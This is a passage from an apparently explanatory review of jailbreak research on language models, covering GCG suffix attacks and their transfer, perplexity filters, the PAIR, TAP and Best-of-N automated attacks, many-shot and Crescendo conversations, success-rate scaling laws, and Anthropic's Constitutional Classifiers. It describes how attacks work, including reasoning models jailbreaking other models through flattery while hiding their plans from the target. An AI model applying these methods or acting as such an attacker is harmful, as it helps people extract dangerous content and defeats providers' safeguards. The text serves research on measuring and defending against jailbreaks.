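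They then tried the attack on closed models, to which they had only black-box access. The program used versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models, to search for text. The team added this text to 388 new harmful instructions and sent them to commercial systems. The table gives the percentage of instructions that each system followed. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if any of four added texts worked.

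| Target model | Instruction alone | One added text | Any of four added texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude Instant 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The success rates vary greatly, even between two models from the same company. The PaLM 2 figures are somewhat inflated, because the team checked eight replies to each attempt and counted it as a success if any reply was harmful.

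Zou and colleagues suggested that the success rate on GPT-3.5 was high because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies, which made it partly a copy of the model under attack. Research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer unusually well between a model and its copies. The team proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the success rates rose.

Transfer to the closed models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, apparently because the text had overfitted to the models used in the search. One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording by hand each instruction that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked.

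The team told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the results before publishing them and expected the printed examples to stop working. Before the paper, people had written nearly all jailbreaks by hand, and developers had trained their models against the tricks that people try. GCG mattered because it showed that a machine could produce many jailbreaks, and that some of them would work on a model its users could not inspect.

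### How far the added text carries over

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) objected to the word "universal" in the earlier paper's title. They repeated the search on the same combinations of open models and tested the resulting text on 13 open models. They measured its effect in percentage points, as the share of harmful replies with the text added minus the share without it. This is stricter than reporting the success rate alone, which makes any attack look effective on a model that already answers harmful requests.

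Added text transferred inconsistently between models. It often worked on models trained only on example replies, but mostly failed on the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling models, which were also trained with RLHF or a related method that uses preferences between replies. For three of those models, the average gain was zero. Text did not transfer between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 in either direction.

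Even direct attacks on the preference-trained models often failed. Three searches on the larger Llama-2 model produced an average gain of 4 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the 84 per cent that Zou and colleagues reported for the smaller model, but the two studies judged replies differently, and the search depends heavily on luck. Of three texts that Meade and colleagues made for both Llama-2 models together, two produced no harmful replies. A paper that reports its best run can therefore make an attack look much more effective than one that reports an average.

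Meade and colleagues argued that GCG doesn't reliably find text that transfers to well-trained models, though they accepted that such text may exist. They did not claim that the original results were wrong. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4. Their evidence that GCG is unreliable for this purpose is strong, and it fits the original table, where attacks on Claude 2 rarely succeeded.

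Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) later looked for the causes of transfer inside the models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on four small open models, which produced 10,000 suffixes per model, and tried these on requests other than the ones used to find them. Some requests were easy to unlock with almost any suffix, and some suffixes worked on a wide range of requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

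The best predictors involved the refusal direction, a pattern of activations that earlier work had linked to refusing. Requests that activated it weakly were easier to jailbreak. Texts transferred better if they moved the activations further in the opposite direction, while perpendicular shifts mattered less and their effect depended on the model. Similarity in meaning between requests made little difference. Text made on Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than text made on Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2.

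On this account, a transfer rate depends as much on the request and the target's training as on the attack, so the high rate for GPT-3.5 and the low one for Claude 2 could both be accurate. Nobody outside the companies can check this on the closed models, because measuring a refusal direction requires the weights. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) adds that GCG's text may leave a model's internal refusal signal fairly strong, and links this to GCG succeeding less often than attacks that suppress the signal more.

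### Catching text that no one would write

GCG keeps whichever token lowers the loss, whether or not the text is readable, so the result is usually a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. Zou and colleagues noticed occasional phrases that made some sense, but most of the text clearly doesn't look like an ordinary message.

Jain and colleagues used this to build a simple defence. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ:

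log perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is the same kind of quantity as the loss in GCG, but averaged over the tokens and applied to the user's message instead of the reply. If a model gives every token in a message a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median perplexity of 29,885 for the text GCG adds, which is equivalent to choosing each token from about 30,000 equally likely ones.

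A perplexity filter blocks messages whose perplexity is above a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value for any plain request in AdvBench, so that the filter would respond to strange text and not to a harmful subject. They tested one version that scored the whole message and another that scored short stretches separately, so that a long, fluent request could not hide a short run of nonsense. With five open models, scoring stretches separately caught every GCG attack, and scoring the whole message missed at most 1 per cent.

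But the filter also flagged harmless messages. The version that scored short stretches of text blocked 9 per cent of ordinary instructions on average, and 16 per cent when Guanaco was the scoring model. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to turn away about one user in ten, and suggested using high perplexity as a reason for further checks instead. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which reports tests of Google's models, notes that program code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity. The filter adds little computation, since a model already calculates these probabilities as it reads.

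An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss, so that the program searches for text that is both effective and fluent. Jain and colleagues tried this and found that the two aims conflicted. As they gave fluency more weight, the success rate soon fell below that of plain requests with no added text. They suggested that defences might work better for language than they had for images, but warned that this depended on the search methods available in 2023.

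That warning proved justified within about six months. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) confirmed that a filter could perfectly separate ordinary GCG text from natural prompts. But an adaptive attack then produced text with much lower perplexity than natural prompts, which the filter could not detect. Other researchers aimed for readable text from the start. AutoDAN, for example, automatically searches for coherent prompts. *Logit-Gap Steering* reports a median perplexity of 23 for the added text in some of its own attacks, which the standard filters miss.

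The Gemini tests led to the same conclusion from the defender's side. They used prompt injection, with hostile text hidden in an email. The perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. Perplexity filtering therefore stops the original form of GCG but few other attacks.

Another weakness of GCG's text is that it works only if it reaches the model almost unchanged. A defence called SmoothLLM makes small random changes to the characters in a message before the model answers. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red-teaming, reports that this brought GCG's success rate below 1 per cent.

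Providers can also check the model's reply, and this check doesn't depend on the form of the request. *Logit-Gap Steering* reports that GCG succeeded on 65 per cent of requests within eight tries, averaged over 13 models. When a classifier blocked replies it judged harmful, the success rate fell to 8.5 per cent. The same classifier cut the success rate of the strongest attack in the comparison from 77 to 17.5 per cent.

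### What the method can still do

GCG is still a standard part of tests of new attacks and defences, and these tests show that it has become much less effective. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 harmful requests to six models with text from several white-box searches, and counted a request as successful if any of 15 attempts worked. GCG's text succeeded for 99 per cent of requests on GPT-3.5, 15 per cent on GPT-4o and 2 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.

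Plain requests, given the same number of attempts, succeeded 56, 7 and 5 per cent of the time. GCG's text roughly doubled the low success rate on GPT-4o and did not make Claude Sonnet 4 more likely to comply. Repeated attempts also inflate an attack's success rate, since GPT-3.5 answered over half the plain requests when they were repeated.

*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports a GCG success rate of 31 per cent on GPT-4.1 and zero on GPT-5. Several well-known attacks that need no gradients also scored zero on GPT-5, so the result is better evidence of GPT-5's resistance than of a weakness in using gradients. Not every attack in Luo and Han's white-box group did as badly as GCG. One they call Adaptive succeeded on 44 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 but only 9 per cent of those to GPT-4o.

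These figures are hard to compare over time. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacking language models is making little measurable progress, notes that companies may keep updating and patching their closed models as new attacks appear. A low rate might mean that safety training has improved in general, or only that a provider has blocked this kind of text. The transfer tests also don't show whether a gradient search on GPT-5 itself would find weaknesses, because they use only text made on other models. Only OpenAI can run that search, since it requires GPT-5's weights.

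An attacker can run the search directly on an open-weight model. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with three models in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, using GPT-4o to judge whether the replies were harmful. The attack succeeded on 63 per cent of AdvBench requests with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, 40 per cent with a Llama model of one billion, and 4 per cent with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion. The rate for gpt-oss-20b was 12 per cent on requests for harmful code.

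Tan and colleagues at the company Hydrox AI concluded that larger models resist better because the search becomes harder. Their experiment can't establish that, because the three models come from different developers with different safety training. The team also ran a relatively small search to save compute, which may have weakened the attack most on the largest model.

Their comparison of scoring methods is more useful. Much of the earlier research counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. By that measure, the success rate was 93 per cent instead of 63 for the Qwen model, and 69 per cent instead of 40 for the Llama model. A reply can contain no refusal phrase and still be nonsense or harmless, so older success rates for GCG that used this measure are probably too high.

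Gradient search is also an odd choice for someone who wants harmful output from an open-weight model. Jain and colleagues pointed out that a person with the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses, and then doesn't need to add any text to the prompt. The method is more useful to developers and researchers who want to know how a model behaves under more pressure than ordinary requests apply. Such tests are still necessary in 2026 because a model that refuses plain harmful requests well may still be easy to jailbreak, as Mia and colleagues found.

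Gradient search is not always the stronger attack, even when the model's weights are available. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with TAP, a black-box method in which one language model writes attacks on another. The researchers tested prompt injection against AI agents with access to tools such as email and banking, and used a program to check whether the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded 45 per cent of the time and GCG 24 per cent. The researchers attributed the gap to GCG's unstable search under a reasonable computing budget. Text that GCG had produced on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. TAP, which could try its attacks on GPT-5 directly, succeeded in about 5 per cent of attempts, and in about 30 per cent of cases when it had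 four independent tries.

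## Automated attacks through the ordinary chat interface

TAP, the method that beat gradient search in the tests by Hofer and colleagues, needs only black-box access. Attacks of this kind work directly on commercial models and don't depend on text made on one model working on another. Some revise a prompt after each refusal. Others try the same request thousands of times or make a single prompt or conversation very long.

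### The loop of attacker, target and judge

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which one language model writes jailbreaks to use against another. The attacker model receives a description of the harmful content to obtain and general guidance on persuasion. It returns a prompt and a short assessment of how the prompt improves on earlier ones. The target model receives only that prompt, with no record of previous attempts, and replies. A judge model receives the prompt and the reply and decides whether the attack worked. If it did not, the program adds the prompt, reply and verdict to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes a new prompt.

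The loop stops when the judge reports a success or the program reaches its query limit. In the main tests, the limit was 90 queries per harmful request, divided among many short parallel searches.

The team tried 100 harmful requests on seven models. PAIR got the open model Vicuna to comply with 88 per cent of them, Google's Gemini Pro with 73 per cent, GPT-3.5 with 51 per cent and GPT-4 with 48 per cent. Llama-2 complied with 4 per cent, an early Claude model with 3 per cent and Claude 2 with none. GCG, the gradient method, succeeded on 56 per cent of the requests on Vicuna and used about 256,000 queries for each. A successful PAIR search on Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost less than three US cents, while GCG ran for nearly two hours on a specialised processor.

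The "twenty queries" in the paper's title counts only successful attacks. These took an average of 10 queries on Vicuna, 24 on GPT-4 and 33 on GPT-3.5, but PAIR failed on about half the requests to the two OpenAI models. If each failure used the full 90 queries, PAIR used about 120 queries per success on GPT-4 and more than 2,000 on Llama-2, which is still far fewer than GCG needed.

Learning from refusals also contributed less to PAIR's success than its design suggests. The first or second prompt in a search was the most likely to work. Later prompts had diminishing returns, and in very long searches the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Much of PAIR's success therefore came from trying many different opening prompts.

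Success also depended on the attacker model, and the largest was not the most effective. The open model Mixtral jailbroke Vicuna on 88 per cent of the requests, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5's own safety training made it a worse attacker.

Perplexity filters catch nearly all of GCG's text but do little against PAIR, because PAIR writes ordinary prose. On GPT-4, such a filter lowered PAIR's success rate from 48 to 40 per cent, while SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to the message, lowered it from 48 to 25 per cent. Both tests reused prompts written for the undefended model, so an attack adapted to the defences might have succeeded more often.

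### Branching, mutation and stored strategies

TAP, short for "tree of attacks with pruning", keeps PAIR's loop, but at each step the attacker model writes several variations of a prompt, so the search branches like a tree. Before the program sends these to the target, another model discards those that have strayed from the goal, which saves queries. After the target replies, the program keeps only the branches with the best scores.

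Other methods imitate evolution. AutoDAN, for example, starts with jailbreaks written by people, then recombines and rewords them. It keeps the prompts for which the target model assigns the highest probability to a compliant answer and uses them in the next round. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnose Before You Refine* that methods like this need likelihood scores that many commercial services do not provide.

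GPTFuzzer needs only the target model's replies to find jailbreaks. It adapts fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program randomly altered inputs to find bugs. GPTFuzzer picks a jailbreak template from a pool, has a language model alter it and tries the result on the target. If a judge model finds that the altered template worked, GPTFuzzer adds it to the pool.

Despite its name, AutoDAN-Turbo is closer to PAIR than to AutoDAN. When a revised prompt scores better than the one before it, a model summarises the change as a strategy and stores it. Unlike PAIR, which starts every search from scratch, AutoDAN-Turbo looks up stored strategies in later attacks, including attacks on different requests.

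Tan, Hsu and colleagues compared three of these methods on recent commercial models, using 100 requests from AdvBench and allowing ten queries for each. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each method succeeded.

| Target model | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 39 | 67 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 22 | 62 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 2 | 15 | 4 |

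TAP's branching and pruning clearly made good use of a small number of queries. The comparison may put AutoDAN-Turbo at a disadvantage, because ten queries give it little opportunity to build up strategies. It also doesn't count the extra work TAP's attacker does before anything reaches the target. All three targets are small, cheap models, so the figures are weak evidence about the same companies' flagships. But they show that methods from 2023 still work on some models on sale in 2026, and that providers differ as widely as they did then.

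In PAIR and TAP, the attacker is a general-purpose model following instructions, but researchers have also trained models specifically to attack other models. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes "investigator" models trained by reinforcement learning to write inputs that produce a chosen behaviour in a target model. Some with only one billion parameters could jailbreak much larger models.

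### Reasoning models as attackers

A reasoning model works through a problem in a draft before it replies. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested whether such models could carry out a whole attack without a specially built search program. They used DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B as attackers. Each received written instructions and a harmful goal, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models without further human intervention.

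Unlike PAIR's target, which receives each prompt as a new request, these targets had the whole conversation as context, so an attacker could gain cooperation with harmless questions and then build on the target's earlier answers. The attackers used flattery and friendly rapport in about 85 per cent of cases, and an educational or research setting in 69 per cent. They kept their plans in the draft, which was not shown to the target.

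The researchers set 70 harmful goals on subjects such as cybercrime, poison and weapons. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5. An attack counted as successful only if the reply scored 5, meaning its guidance was detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

The reported success rate of 97.14 per cent means that 68 of the 70 goals were reached by at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. It does not mean that an attacker has a 97 per cent chance against any particular model. The results for single targets, which still combine all four attackers, ranged from 3 to 90 per cent:

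| Target model | Goals reached by at least one attacker (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9 |
| o4-mini | 34.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0 |

The figure for Claude 4 Sonnet represents two goals out of 70. The study's 2025 preprint gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.8 to 9.8 per cent, so chance can't explain the gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and the other models in the table.

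When the researchers sent the targets the harmful requests directly, no model gave a top-scoring reply more than 4.3 per cent of the time. This comparison is somewhat uneven, because each target received a plain request once but up to 40 messages about the same goal from the four attackers. However, the researchers had set the models to choose words with as little randomness as possible, so repeating a plain request would probably have changed little. The conversations themselves seem to explain most of the difference.

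The attacking models also varied in how often they succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 achieved 90 per cent of the goals on at least one target, Grok 3 Mini 87 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 71 per cent. Qwen3 235B achieved only 13 per cent. It often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue after it had succeeded, while Grok 3 Mini kept prompting the target for more detail.

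Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have made jailbreaking inexpensive and accessible to non-experts. They are largely right about the labour, since one set of instructions replaced a person in thousands of exchanges. But a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear to work. The successful instructions suggested persuasive strategies and explained how to deal with refusals, and the researchers refined them through extensive testing. The attacking models added few ideas of their own. Writing good instructions therefore still takes some skill, but anyone who obtains a copy can use them without it, which is why the researchers withheld theirs.

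Even before these models existed, people needed little technical training to write jailbreaks, so automation mainly saves hours of trial and error. *Summon a demon and bind it*, a study of people who attack language models, discusses the earlier experiment with 92 participants. Participants without computing expertise could write effective jailbreaks by hand, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better.

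The evidence is mixed on whether an attacker model needs to reason. The researchers gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason in a draft, and only 4 of 900 replies from the targets (0.4 per cent) received the top score. With the reasoning attackers, the share was between 2.3 and 7.9 per cent, depending on the subject. But the replies to Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, were on average less harmful than those to DeepSeek-V3. An attacker apparently also has to stay in its role and avoid revealing its plan.

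Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at undermining the safeguards of other models. Four attacking models are too few to establish such a trend. The most resistant target was among the newest models in the study, which suggests that defences can improve along with attacks.

### Many attempts at the same request

An attack can also succeed through repeated random changes to a request, without strategy or persuasion. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that makes small random changes to the characters of a harmful request while keeping it readable. It sends one altered version after another, without using the refusals to choose the next version, until the target gives a harmful reply or the program reaches its limit of N attempts.

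The team tried 159 harmful requests on several leading models of the time. With 10,000 versions of each request, the attack got answers to 89 per cent of the requests from GPT-4o, 78 per cent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 per cent from Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the team sent each request once without changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. The first 100 versions got answers to 50 per cent of the requests from GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and 41 per cent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team also applied the method to images and speech, with somewhat lower success rates on most models.

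People checked every reply that the judge model had flagged, but the researchers counted any relevant harmful information as a success, even if it was incomplete. They also switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, because an attacker could do the same, so the Gemini results describe only the trained model. All the target models are now long out of date.

The attack exploits the randomness in how models pick words, and altering the text adds more randomness. When the researchers resent an altered request that had worked once, it produced a harmful reply only about 30 per cent of the time. They found no pattern among the changes that worked. Sending the unchanged request 500 times also drew harmful replies to some requests, but sending 500 altered versions worked for between 3.5 and 22 times as many, depending on the model.

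Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate approximately followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate, here the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The constants a and b depend on the model. As N grows, the right-hand side approaches zero and the success rate approaches 100 per cent, but more and more slowly.

The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41 per cent at 100 attempts and 78 per cent at 10,000, imply a b of about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the left-hand side. On this curve, the success rate is 62 per cent at 1,000 attempts and would be 88 per cent at 100,000. The researchers used such curves to predict the success rate at 10,000 text attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

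### Long prompts and gradual conversations

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a single long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so after enough of these examples they tend to comply with the real request too. Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic described the attack in 2024, after developers had greatly increased the length of text a model can process at once.

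Anil and colleagues also found a power law. In its simplest form, for n examples:

−log p(harmful reply) ≈ C × n^(−α)

C and α are constants for a given model and task. The formula resembles the one for Best-of-N, but n is the number of examples in one prompt, while N is the number of separate attempts. The result fits Wolf and colleagues' argument about long prompts, except that under a power law each additional example helps less than the one before.

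In the tests by Hughes and colleagues, a prompt with 100 examples unlocked 6.3 per cent of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a single attempt, about ten times the rate for plain requests. Combining the prompt with Best-of-N reduced the number of attempts needed to unlock 74 per cent of the requests from about 6,000 to 274.

Some attacks build up gradually over several messages. In Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published in 2024, the attacker opens with a harmless question about the subject. Each later message refers to the model's last answer and asks for slightly more. The model's own answers become part of the text it continues, and no single message has to contain the whole harmful request.

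Cisco, which sells security products, tested this kind of attack on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, xAI and others in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, no model fully resisted the attacks. The testers adopted personas, reworded requests after refusals and used misleading context. Grok became much more vulnerable with its reasoning mode on, so a result for one configuration of a model may not apply to another.

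Cisco sells protection and so has an interest in such findings, and one success in a thousand conversations would be enough to claim that "no model fully resisted". The range of 3 to 90 per cent that Hagendorff and colleagues measured better shows how much models differ. Cisco's criticism of existing safety tests is better founded, because most of them send a single prompt and stop at the first refusal, while real attackers keep trying.

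### The arithmetic of persistence

A model that refuses 999 harmful requests in every 1,000 sounds safe, but an attacker can ask again. Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 minus the probability that all of them fail:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, a 63 per cent chance in 1,000, and a 99 per cent chance in 5,000. A person would need days to send 5,000 messages by hand, but a program can send them in parallel.

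Better training still helps because it lowers p. If p falls to 0.0001, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. The number of attempts needed is inversely proportional to p, so a provider has to make p extremely small before repeated attempts become impractical.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this formula against the Best-of-N data. It held well for individual requests on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 models, where the probability that every attempt failed fell exponentially as attempts increased. But the average over all requests followed a power law on most of the models.

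### Why real success curves differ

The reason is that p varies from one request to another. Suppose that half the requests in a test succeed once in 100 attempts and the other half once in 100,000. With 1,000 attempts per request, an attacker would succeed on nearly all the easy requests but only 1 per cent of the hard ones, or about 50 per cent overall. If every request instead had the average probability of about one in 200, the same number of attempts would succeed on 99 per cent of them.

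Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law appears when there are enough very hard requests, whose chance of success on a single attempt, p, is distributed in a particular way near 0. Attacks succeed on the easy requests early, but the hard ones keep the average success rate down for many more attempts. On Llama 3 8B, an open model, Best-of-N succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts. Without very hard requests to slow the curve, the success rate rose faster than a power law.

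Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this idea to make predictions from small tests. They assumed that p varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N this gives:

ASR ≈ 1 − K × N^(−α)

K and α come from the fitted distribution, and α depends on how many requests are very hard. The method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

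The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that on GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM did better than Best-of-N's random changes with one attempt, but worse with 15 or more. A test limited to one attempt can therefore rank the wrong attack as more dangerous.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. He borrows a model from physics in which a particle escapes from a trap by crossing a barrier. The probability that a given version of a request produces a harmful reply is:

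p = exp(−B − h/T)

B is the model's basic resistance to the request, and h is an additional obstacle that depends on the random changes in that version. T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. A higher temperature makes h easier to overcome but leaves B unchanged.

Each request has a barrier E, equal to −log of its success probability averaged over many versions of the request. A request with E = 3 succeeds about once in 20 attempts, and one with E = 9 about once in 8,100. An attacker with N attempts can expect to succeed on requests with barriers below about log N, so making ten times as many attempts raises that limit by about 2.3, whatever N is.

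In the models Biroli tested, the barriers roughly followed a bell curve, which has fewer very high barriers than a power law requires. The share of requests that survive therefore shrinks at an increasing rate, and no single exponent fits the whole decline. In one set of measurements, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred.

A power law fitted to a small test will therefore overestimate how many requests the model keeps refusing. Hughes and colleagues had noticed errors in this direction, since their forecasts of attack success were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. Biroli fitted his model to 100 versions of each request and predicted the share that would still be refused after 10,000. On two Qwen models, his predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the method of Feng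 and colleagues.

Biroli also disagrees with *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) about what happens at very large numbers of attempts. That paper reports that a strong enough attack changes the power law into an exponential, so the remaining requests succeed after far fewer attempts. Its tests included Claude Sonnet 4.5. Biroli attributes the change to the small size of the test sets. Once only the hardest request is left, the average follows the exponential curve for that request. When he used larger sets of requests, the change came after more attempts, as his explanation predicts. This is good evidence for his explanation in the models he tested, but it doesn't rule out a real change under the stronger attacks that Halder and colleagues studied.

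Biroli tested only open-weight models with three to nine billion parameters. In most experiments he altered the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires white-box access. He changed the prompt's characters only in a smaller check. Automated judges disagreed widely about which replies were harmful, so the shape of his curves is more reliable than their height.

These curves describe a collection of requests, but most attackers want an answer to a particular one. The simple formula applies to that request with its own p, which the attacker doesn't know in advance. The attacker might get an answer after 20 attempts, or still not have one after a million. Hughes and colleagues found that requests that were hard to jailbreak on one model were usually hard on the others too, so switching to another provider may not help much.

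### Safeguards that raise the cost of volume

The arithmetic so far applies only if nobody reacts to the failed attempts. A provider can limit how many messages an account may send, close suspicious accounts and check whole conversations for signs of an attack. All of these measures make it harder to keep trying, but they work against different attacks.

A rate limit slows attacks that need thousands of attempts. At 100 messages an hour, 5,000 attempts from one account would take just over two days. The limit does little against PAIR or TAP, which need a few dozen queries, or against requests that Best-of-N can jailbreak in few attempts. On the Claude and GPT models, more than half the jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues found with 10,000 attempts came within the first 100. An attacker can also use several accounts, so the effectiveness of a rate limit depends on how hard it is to open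 new ones.

Closing accounts lowers the attacker's odds much more. Suppose again that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, and also has a 1 per cent chance of getting the account closed. The attacker's chance of a success before losing the account is about 0.001 / 0.011, or 9 per cent, however many attempts they planned. They would need about 11 accounts for each expected success, instead of one. Thousands of slightly altered copies of a refused request should also be easier to detect than a single well-written prompt.

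Neither measure works well against attacks that build up gradually over a conversation, which may take only ten messages that each look harmless. A filter has to check the whole conversation to detect such an attack. Filtering the model's replies can also help. If a filter stopped 99 of every 100 harmful replies at random, a persistent attacker would need 100 times as many attempts on average. Real filters tend to miss the same kinds of content each time, so they would give less protection against an attacker who found one of those gaps.

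Hagendorff and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, attaching to every message the target received a fixed reminder to refuse if any earlier message had asked for something harmful or moved towards it. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only 5 of 900 messages then produced a reply with the top harm score. The average of the highest harm scores fell from 4.0 to 2.6 on the six-point scale. They tested the reminder on only ten of the goals and did not measure how many harmless conversations it would disrupt. The attacker had also prepared for targets without the reminder.

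None of these measures restrains someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, where only the hardware limits the number of attempts.

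## Filters and monitoring around the model

Rate limits and account closures make repeated attempts harder without checking what a message contains. To check content, providers place classifiers both before and after the trained model. Anthropic has published the rules, training method and test results for its system, Constitutional Classifiers.

### From written rules to a trained filter

A classifier of this kind is a language model that developers have trained further to estimate the probability that a text is harmful. The software around it blocks the text if the estimate is above a threshold. Training requires many examples of harmful and harmless text, and these are hard to collect for a subject such as chemical weapons.

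Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a language model to write training examples for their classifiers. They started from a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited subjects in ordinary English. Its rules on chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines, but prohibit help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote requests on each subject, along with harmful and harmless replies. The team translated and paraphrased these examples and disguised them with known jailbreak techniques to cover unfamiliar forms of the same content. They also added ordinary harmless text from contractors to reduce false positives. When a new danger appears, developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

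The system has two classifiers. The input classifier checks the request before the model answers. The output classifier checks the reply while the model is producing it, because chat services display each word as it comes and a check at the end would be too late. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. The service stops the reply at the first token t for which

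p(harmful | x₁ … xₜ) > τ

Here x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far and τ is the threshold. A reply about chemistry might score low through a general introduction and cross the threshold when it reaches a prohibited step. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful reply early. Training therefore compares the classifier's estimate at every token with the label for the whole text.

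### Thousands of hours of red-teaming

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the classifiers in place, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The reward for a successful report was up to $15,000, and payments totalled $95,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

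An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unprotected model would give, no report succeeded on more than five. Much of the partial success came from weaknesses in the scoring. For example, very long replies earned points for technical detail that would have been little use to an attacker.

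One reported attack appeared to succeed completely, but the cause was a software error. The error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply, so a filter can fail even when it classifies a reply correctly.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. The team then built a second version with smaller classifiers, more rules about harmless content and different thresholds. They tested it on chemical-weapons questions, using jailbreak techniques that were absent from the training data. The classifiers cut the share of successful attempts from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

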